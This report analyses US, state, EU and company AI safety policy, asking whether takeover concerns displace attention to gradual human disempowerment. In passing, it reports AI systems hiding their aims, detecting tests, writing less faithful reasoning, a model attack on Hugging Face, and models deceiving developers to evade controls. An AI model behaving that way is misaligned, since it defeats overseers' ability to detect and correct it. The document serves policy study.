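Kokotajlo's (2026) *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* begins with a process that looks like gradual erosion and ends with a warning about takeover. He told senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies plan to automate the rest of AI research. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. He said people today are like managers with AI employees, but after automation they would be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs. They would depend on explanations written by AI systems to understand what was going on, while everything moved faster and faster.

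He supported this with a statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that engineers were "rapidly increasing their dependence on the models even to perceive the world". Selsam barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage closely with a model's explanations. In May 2023, Altman had told the Senate that as models improved, ordinary ChatGPT users might apply "less and less of their own discriminating thought process" to the answers. By 2026, an expert at his company was describing something similar. Selsam's account is one person's experience and may not be typical, but it is more direct evidence of growing dependence than most of what Congress had heard before.

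As in gradual disempowerment, no AI system has to want power for any of this to happen. Kokotajlo then turns to takeover, adding that AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, and sometimes hide it. He expects this to become harder to detect because models are increasingly able to detect when people are testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less useful guide to what they are doing, and they are getting better at hacking, which could help them destroy the evidence.

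His argument therefore combines two conditions, which can be separated:

| | People can still check the work themselves | People depend on AI explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems report honestly | People stay in charge | People approve decisions they no longer understand |
| AI systems hide their aims | People have a good chance of noticing | People may lose control without noticing |

Kokotajlo fears the scenario in the bottom right of the table. The top right is closer to gradual disempowerment, because the AI systems there are honest but the people nominally in charge still have little to contribute. Alignment research would move a company from the bottom row to the top. Moving the company from right to left would require people to keep doing enough of the work to understand it, even when that made the company slower than its rivals.

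The testimony resembles the second half of *What failure looks like*, in which society comes to depend on AI systems before they stop cooperating. But Kokotajlo described dependence mainly inside a few companies, while Christiano, like Kulveit and colleagues, wrote about it across a whole society. Kokotajlo mentioned that the systems would transform the economy and become part of the military, but he didn't explain how workers or voters would lose their leverage.

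Kokotajlo's two recommendations also affect gradual erosion differently. The first was much greater transparency. METR had been able to investigate only one of OpenAI's incidents and had spent six days on the premises. Kokotajlo compared this to visiting Jurassic Park after a death and being forbidden to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Better information about how companies use AI might reveal growing dependence as well as sabotage, especially if companies also had to report how much of their research people still checked.

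Kokotajlo's second proposal was to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use around half of their computing power this way, and suggested 10% as an example of a limit. A company with 100 units of computing power would then cut this use from 50 units to 10, freeing 40 for safety research, useful products and lower prices. Slower automation of research would give people longer to understand each new system. However, cheaper and more plentiful AI could encourage other employers, such as insurance companies and tax offices, to replace their staff sooner, so the limit might increase their dependence on AI even as it reduced OpenAI's.

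Kokotajlo's testimony ends with a takeover, so a researcher who gave each testimony a single label would put it under takeover. Coding each passage separately would also show a good deal of gradual erosion. A count of hearings based on single labels would therefore miss the clearest account of growing dependence in these sessions, which came from a writer best known for a takeover story, *AI 2027*. The story and the attack both seem to have contributed to his appearance, since the attack gave Hawley a reason to hold a hearing and the story had probably helped to make Kokotajlo an obvious person to invite.

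### A British inquiry and the choice of hearings

Takeover receives less attention when an inquiry covers AI broadly. In August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report on the governance of AI that listed twelve challenges. Bias came first, privacy second, employment tenth and the existential challenge last, though the order does not necessarily reflect importance. No challenge was devoted to a gradual loss of human influence, but those on employment and access to computing power touched on parts of it. Like the American hearings of May 2023, the list covered many present harms, some takeover risk and a few aspects of gradual erosion.

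Counting only hearings like Hawley's would greatly overestimate the share of time spent on takeover. For example, a legislature might spend 100 hours a year on AI, five of them in hearings on rogue systems. If takeover filled 80% of those five hours and 4% of the other 95, it would take up 7.8 hours in total, or about 8%. A study of the rogue AI hearings alone would put the share at 80%, about ten times as high.

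The Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum, in December 2023, was on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. By contrast, the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026) describes a June 2026 hearing on cybersecurity, infrastructure and American leadership in technology, held the month before the Hugging Face attack became public. Someone who had read only one of these documents could think it was typical of what lawmakers heard.

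The attack also brought rogue AI into hearings on other subjects. At a telecommunications hearing that summer, according to a Senate Commerce Committee transcript (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell raised the attack, moved on to biological weapons that AI could help design, and then said, "But we still need to compete." She covered takeover, misuse and national rivalry in a few sentences. Because the hearing was about telecommunications, any discussion these remarks displaced was more likely about broadband than about other AI harms such as biased hiring.

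Lawmakers also hear about AI risk in private meetings that have no public transcript. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a closed, hour-long meeting on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. No AI company was due to speak. Sanders wanted to discuss the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", which suggests that private briefings may give takeover more time than public hearings do. OpenAI told *Roll Call* that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, but outsiders cannot classify what was said in them.

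What people say in a legislature is also a poor guide to what it will do. In May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a new agency should license powerful AI systems, and both Altman and Marcus agreed within moments. More than three years later, at the rogue AI hearing, Senator Andy Kim was still explaining why the country could not rely on the companies' voluntary commitments. At the April roundtable, Representative Maxwell Frost had said he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place.

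## Which risks bills and laws address

Congress has passed more AI legislation than Frost's remark suggests. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory runs AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 measures that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them from the yearly defence authorisation acts. These measures typically commission studies, support research or bring officials and companies together. Very few impose requirements on AI systems.

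AGORA has one set of labels for "risk-related concepts", which are features that make a system more or less risky, and another for harms, which are the real-world consequences. About twice as many of the measures address risks as address harms. Security is the most common risk label, followed by reliability and safety. The most common harm labels are for harm to health or safety, rights or liberties, and infrastructure.

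ETO's examples of "safety" are military systems that have to operate without GPS and a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks, which are a form of misuse. Neither example is about rogue AI, and neither takeover nor a gradual loss of human influence is among the common labels. Congress therefore passed little about takeover in these five years that could have displaced laws on bias or fraud. ETO suggests that legislators were more interested in harnessing AI than in its drawbacks, which agrees with Leach's finding that promises of benefit recurred throughout the Senate hearings.

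### What state committees worried about

Committee reports show what officials considered, including ideas that never became law. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and 18 had published reports, nearly all of them since 2023. The researchers recorded which risks each report mentioned and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a database that draws on 65 research documents about AI risk.

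| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 16% | 41% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 11% | 35% |
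| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

The committees mentioned discrimination, fraud and jobs about as often as researchers did. No report mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, and only one mentioned a loss of human agency. Since officials neglected gradual erosion even where they gave takeover no attention, takeover stories can hardly explain the neglect. It fits better with the view that institutions deal with harms they already know how to handle.

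Migineishvili and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the committees treated risks as separate technical faults. For example, they reduced biased decisions to a problem of assessing the model, and rarely asked who gains power when an agency adopts it. The choice of participants may have contributed, since 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee came from industry and three from civic groups. The reports also discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and for agriculture they mentioned no risks.

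Because there are only 18 reports, each accounts for more than five percentage points, and a passing mention counted as much as a whole chapter. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is also lopsided, because the repository draws on documents written to catalogue risks. The gap on concentrated power was not statistically significant, although the gaps on human agency and on AI with its own goals were.

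A committee report is also a weak guide to later legislation. California's 2023 report, like the others, did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, but in 2025 the state enacted a law with a clause on models that escape human control.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

That law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones, to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. These duties centre on catastrophic risk, which the law defines by several conditions that must all hold:

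- There is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

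New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill used a different term, "critical harm", and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and adopted that law's threshold of 50 people. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that both state laws require the harm to come from a single incident.

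Gradual erosion is far from meeting this definition. Suppose that insurers use a frontier model to replace 10,000 claims handlers who each earn $60,000 a year. Within two years the workers lose $1.2 billion in wages, which is more than the threshold. But future wages are not property, the loss comes from many employers' separate decisions, and the model has only followed its owners' instructions. If the workers also lose influence over the government, that is neither an injury nor a loss of property. This case would fall outside the law even without the single-incident condition, because it would still fail the other conditions.

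The definition would cover the final stage of some gradual scenarios. SB 53 would require a developer to plan for its model's part in the cyberattack that ends Kasirzadeh's scenario, but not for the years of social decay before it. In the scenario Christiano describes, the law would apply only once the AI systems stopped cooperating.

Legislators did not write the definition around takeover either. Helping someone make weapons is misuse, and a human criminal could start an unsupervised cyberattack. Only the clause on evading control is specific to AI systems that escape from people, and it requires injury or property loss on a large scale, so a bloodless takeover might not qualify at first. The rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would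 not have qualified under that clause, but it might have qualified under another, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

Legislators outside California have borrowed the wording of its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

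### Systemic risk in the European Union

European law could more easily cover gradual erosion. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that stems from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The harm may be to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition does not require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident, so a slow loss of human influence could plausibly meet it.

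A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details, and companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The code lists features that contribute to a systemic risk. These include effects that compound and are hard to reverse, which fit gradual erosion well, and harm that arrives too fast for people to respond, which is closer to takeover. But it specifies only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

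Under the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a tax office replaced its inspectors with an obedient AI system, officials could still shut it down, so they would not have lost control in the code's sense. But they might be unable to do without it, because nobody else would know how to collect the taxes.

Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. This would cover an AI-run propaganda campaign, but probably not the cultural drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because nobody plans it. Signatories are also expected to look for other systemic risks, and the code lists concentration of power among the subjects to consider. A company could add gradual erosion to its own list of risks, but it has no duty to.

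### Federal proposals in 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted no law setting safety requirements for developers of frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The federal proposals therefore show what some legislators wanted, and may never bind a company.

Among these texts, the history of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a case of crowding out. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a broader draft that included a separate title on the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July they introduced FRONTIER, which turned only one part of that draft into a bill, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The bill kept the part requiring audits and transparency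 from frontier developers and did not include the workforce title.

The sponsors had drafted the audit rules before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, though the bill followed within days of the company's admission of the attack. A critic could say that concern about catastrophe had pushed jobs off the agenda. But the sponsors may have gone ahead with the part on which they agreed most, and a workforce bill could follow separately. Their drafting notes, if published, would be better evidence than the timing.

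The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, closely follows California's definition. It has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and adds cyber weapons to the weapons listed. It also requires the harm to come from a single incident, a condition that FPF found missing from the June draft. Its definition of property damage excludes any fall in the value of shares, so if AI made a whole industry worthless, the shareholders' losses would not count towards the $1 billion. Unlike SB 53, the bill treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt.

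Under its standard, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. Suppose a model would save employers $10 billion a year in wages. A regulator could count the saving as a benefit but could not count the workers' lost income against it, because lost income is not a catastrophic risk. The test would tend to favour the kind of automation that drives gradual erosion.

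*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by December. Trahan's revised FRONTIER bill, which Obernolte did not formally sponsor, set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

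The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing gradual erosion. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. The act would address the dependence inside AI companies that Kokotajlo described to the Senate.

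But the oversight rule would apply to AI developers, so a bank or a welfare office could still replace its staff. The liability rule would not help those workers either, because their employer intended to replace them. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force. The three sponsors' statements do not mention jobs and suggest that they had other dangers in mind. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs names threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and Don Beyer refers to "recent AI incidents".

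Hashim and colleagues describe no clause on employment or concentrated power in any of the three bills, though their comparison is short and may have missed minor provisions. They report that none of the bills would override stronger state laws. If a federal law on catastrophic risk did, it could remove protection against present harms by cancelling state rules on subjects such as hiring or chatbots. The June draft had contained provisions to override state law. In September, a coalition of consumer and AI safety groups had urged senators to preserve the states' right to go further, in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

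Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal on 23 September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

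Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative tests for superintelligence. A system meets the first if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government, which describes a takeover. It meets the second if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, whatever its aims. The second test would cover an obedient system that could do most people's jobs, so the ban might do more against gradual erosion than any other proposal here, even though the summary contains no clause on jobs or dependence. It might also cover some models already on sale, depending on how a regulator read "broad range".

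Narrower systems could still cause a good deal of erosion. An AI that processed only benefit claims would pass both tests, and a government could replace thousands of officials with such systems.

Sanders had tied the subjects together more openly in March, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That bill would stop data centre construction until Congress enacted safeguards against AI's dangers. Its findings, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quote Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, alongside warnings of catastrophe. The shift from March to September could mean that Sanders had come to put takeover ahead of jobs, or only that he wrote a second bill for a second problem. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to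 Ban Artificial Superintelligence* brings in power concentration by presenting the ban as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", but the summary includes no limit on how much of the industry one person or company may own.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Provision closest to gradual erosion | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Enacted | Models that evade control | Obedient AI that replaces people |
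| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California's | The same |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enacted, with a voluntary code | Risks to society as a whole | Companies need not assess erosion |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Reports on loss of control of a model | Lost jobs and dependence |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release | Depends on what regulators test |
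| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Minimum levels of human oversight | Employers outside the AI industry |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Proposed | Ban on AI that broadly matches people | Narrow systems that replace staff |

Some legislators have tried to cover catastrophe and other harms together. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell set out six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The principles are a framework for future legislation and create no duties themselves.

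### Laws on deepfakes, chatbots and "nudification"

Congress has so far passed a law on deepfakes but has only proposals on frontier safety. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. The federal record therefore suggests that laws on catastrophic risk have not displaced laws on present harms.

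California enacted both kinds of law within weeks of each other. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and in mid-October he signed SB 243, on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets users injured by a violation sue. New York's rules on companion chatbots took effect that November, a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The number of state AI laws had already grown from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, according to figures that Migineishvili and colleagues cite.

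California's record supports the critics most strongly on workplace issues. That same October, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the bill that dealt most directly with people losing their say to machines. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. But he objected that the bill placed broad and unfocused duties on business, and did not argue that frontier safety should come first.

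The EU has both added and postponed AI rules. An amendment to the AI Act banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants, for instance, now have until December 2027 to comply. The rules on systemic risk from general-purpose models had already started to apply in August 2025. The European Commission proposed the delay because technical standards were late and it wanted to ease the burden on business. Concern about takeover was not among its reasons, even though the delay means that protections against catastrophe apply earlier than protections against bias.

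Competition and industry also influence federal policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the Trump administration turned from managing AI's risks to winning a race with China, and set out to remove rules it considered burdensome. That policy threatens laws on both bias and catastrophe, so takeover accounts are not necessarily the reason for the shortage of federal protection against present harms.

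Individual legislators seem able to promote both kinds of law. Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, also sponsors the SAFE KIDS Act, a proposal to regulate children's use of chatbots. *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, from the office of Sen. John Curtis, says parents need to know that AI tools are not fostering "unhealthy emotional dependence". The bill is one of the few federal proposals to treat dependence on AI as a harm in itself, though it concerns a child's attachment to a chatbot and not a society's reliance on machines.

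Dates and totals cannot rule out a smaller displacement effect. A better test would compare states that debated a frontier bill with similar states that did not. Suppose the first group passed an average of four laws a year on present harms before the debate and six afterwards, while the second group went from four to seven. The comparison would suggest that the debate displaced an average of one law a year in the first group, even though that group passed more laws than before. Researchers would also need to weight the laws by what they require, since a ban on one kind of app is easier to pass than a rule on how employers may use AI.

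## Which risks company safety frameworks measure

Safety frameworks came before the laws that now require them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A risk that companies leave out of their frameworks could therefore easily be left out of the law too.

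### From a threat to a safeguard

To write a safety framework, a company imagines how AI could contribute to a severe harm, works out which capabilities a model would need to do so, and designs tests for them. It then sets a capability threshold and decides which safeguards a model that reaches it needs.

For example, OpenAI has taken a model through all five steps for cyberattacks. The worst cyber scenario in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a catastrophe in which somebody acting alone hacks military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself. To make that possible, a model would have to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached this threshold. If the results are unclear, an internal committee can ask for slower checks,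 such as trials by outside experts. The committee makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decide.

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, and development must stop until OpenAI has specified them.

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. A threshold can thus slow a company down, but OpenAI also cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason, so it is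 hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused.

Gradual erosion is easy enough to describe. Employers and ministries replace their staff with AI until people have little economic or political leverage left. The dangerous ability is harder to restrict, because it is the ability to do ordinary work well, which is what customers pay for. A company can train a model to refuse to help with a weapon and still sell it to chemists, but accountants would have no reason to buy a model that refused to do accounts.

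Testing is harder still, because the harm depends on what happens after release. A company could measure beforehand how well a model drafts regulations, but it could not learn from testing the model whether ministries will dismiss the people who used to draft them, whether anyone will keep the skill, or whether voters will still be able to get rid of the minister.

A threshold for one model also misses the combined effect of many models. Suppose every company promises not to release a model that could replace more than 5% of a country's office workers. If ten companies then release models that each replace a different 4%, 40% of the jobs are gone even though every company has kept its promise.

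The usual safeguards would not help against gradual erosion either. Companies make models refuse dangerous requests and protect them from theft, but a firm that automates its payroll has paid for access and is using the model legally. Withholding the model would work only if rivals withheld theirs. Governments would have to adopt the more promising remedies, such as taxing AI or requiring a person to make certain decisions.

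### What the three companies track

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, according to its list of versions, last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The newest version of Google DeepMind's framework on its *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1, from April 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a category that version 3.1 introduced, so the company was still applying that version, or something very like it, in autumn 2026.

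OpenAI has gone longest without a new version of its safety framework. In a separate document on legal compliance, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. But OpenAI still judged Astra under version 2, from April 2025, and that version appears to have remained in force in December.

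| Risk with a threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Since 2023 | Since 2023 | Biological since 2024, chemical added later |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In the 2024 policy, gone by 2026 | 2023 to April 2025, then research only | In the current version |
| Cyberattacks | None in the current version | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
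| Persuasion or manipulation | None | 2023 to April 2025 | Since September 2025 |
| AI that can survive and copy itself | 2023 to October 2024 | 2023 to April 2025, then research only | Under "autonomy" in 2024 |
| Deceptive or misaligned AI | In the 2026 policy | None, research only | Since February 2025 |
| AI that automates AI research | Since October 2024 | Since 2023, as its own category since April 2025 | Since 2024 |
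| Lost work, dependence or gradual loss of influence | None | None | None |

No company has ever set a threshold for gradual erosion, and most current entries in the table concern misuse rather than takeover. Three of the four domains in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are forms of misuse: weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The fourth combines misaligned AI with automated research. OpenAI tracks two kinds of misuse and one other risk, AI that improves itself. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), two of the four thresholds are for chemical and biological weapons. Misuse therefore accounts for seven of the eleven current entries, so it is hard to argue that fear of rogue AI has pushed it out of company safety work.

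The number of thresholds is a poor guide to where companies put their effort. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins with misaligned AI and devotes more than 60 pages to it. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon starts its risk assessments with weapons. At OpenAI the two subjects overlap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI therefore relies on the same threshold to guard against a model acting on its own and to stop human hackers.

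Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold, even though a Chinese state group had used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage and the company's own models had broken into outside systems. If incidents set priorities, a cyber threshold should have been among the first additions. Anthropic does other work on cybersecurity, so the gap may matter little in practice. A missing threshold therefore does not prove that a company is neglecting a risk.

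One of Anthropic's thresholds comes close to covering gradual erosion. It applies to AI systems that people "highly" rely on, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, and perhaps later in governments. Reliance is half of the gradual-erosion account, but it matters here only because it would make sabotage worse. A developer could satisfy the policy's recommendation by showing that its systems will not sabotage anyone, even if a government could no longer function without them.

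Anthropic's policy omits gradual erosion because the company wants it to cover the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its rules for users and its research on societal impacts, and does not explain how it ranked the risks. A permanent loss of human influence would still fit the policy's definition of "catastrophic risk". The policy uses the term in its plain meaning, with "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as one example, and requires neither a single event nor a minimum number of deaths.

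### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives more detail about how it chooses which risks to track. Since April 2025, it has required a risk to meet five criteria. In the last column of the table below, this report applies these criteria to gradual erosion, which OpenAI did not do.

| Criterion | What it requires | Gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Probably meets it |
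| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Fails |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Unclear, since output may grow as people lose influence |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Probably meets it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Meets it if the loss is permanent |

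The word "or" in the fifth criterion allows some slow risks to qualify. A loss of influence that took forty years would qualify if nobody could reverse it at the end. But people could still reverse it for most of those years, so a company could keep deciding that the risk did not yet qualify. The main barrier to including slow risks is the requirement that they be measurable. Present harms such as wrongful arrests fail for different reasons, because faulty facial recognition was already causing such arrests before 2021 and each arrest falls far below the required severity.

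These criteria also led OpenAI to stop tracking some takeover risks. The 2023 framework had a category for "model autonomy", and a model could reach the highest level by surviving and copying itself in the outside world. In 2025 OpenAI split the category. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk but moved independent long-term action and self-copying to a list of research topics, because its accounts of how they would cause harm were not mature enough. It moved nuclear weapons to the same list, and the reason it gave was the difficulty of testing, since researchers cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI added that nuclear risks would probably be much more severe than radiological ones, so low severity was not the reason for the move.

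Self-improvement is the exception that most resembles a takeover account. OpenAI kept it in its framework because AI research could speed up in a way that is hard to track, and people might then struggle to maintain control of the system. OpenAI can also measure it internally. A model counts as Critical if, for several months, it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold would be four weeks.

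In a footnote, OpenAI comes close to admitting a trade-off. It says it sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", which assumes, as the critics do, that attention is limited. The risks it prioritized were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. If this focus crowded out anything else, concern about catastrophic misuse was at least as responsible as concern about takeover.

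### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks. A model scored High if it was as persuasive as someone who could change a whole country. OpenAI thought such a model could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". A model scored Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which would make it a weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place.

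OpenAI ended that rule in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the change as a sign that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reasons were that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's 2023 definition of a catastrophe, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people, was nearly the same. Persuasion had qualified under that definition for sixteen months, even though a rigged election might have done no physical harm then either. Something else must have changed, perhaps OpenAI's view of how persuasive models would become, or of whether a framework was the right tool. Neither stated reason is about takeover, and OpenAI did not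 claim that persuasion was impossible to test.

OpenAI's first reason for excluding persuasion would also exclude gradual erosion. If a problem needs a solution from society, a company can reasonably say that its own tests will not solve it. But this is also partly true of biological weapons, since governments control access to laboratories and prepare for pandemics. For those weapons, OpenAI set a threshold in its framework and also promised to contribute to public policy, and it could have done both for persuasion.

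OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now handles the risk of persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. Investigators can ban propagandists they find, but they have no persuasiveness threshold at which OpenAI would withhold a model.

Google did the reverse five months later, in September 2025, when version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Such studies are slower and more expensive than automated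 tests, but they make the risk measurable enough for a threshold, so whether a company can test for a risk depends partly on how much it is willing to spend.

When Google updated its safety framework, the Axios headline was about AI resisting shutdown, the part of the update closest to a takeover. The update also extended the framework to political and social harm, which a reader could easily have missed. The framework classifies manipulation as misuse. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) justified its definitions as a way to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance.

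OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, and Google made the opposite decision in the same year. Both companies had heard the same stories about takeover, so the stories alone cannot explain OpenAI's decision. They might have influenced one company more than the other, but the published reasons contain no sign of it.

Even Google's version covers only a small part of gradual erosion. It addresses the deliberate use of a model to manipulate people, but the cultural drift that worries Kulveit and colleagues can happen without a manipulator. Google has since added lower "tracked" levels that trigger safeguards earlier. These cover weapons, automated research and misaligned AI, but so far not manipulation.

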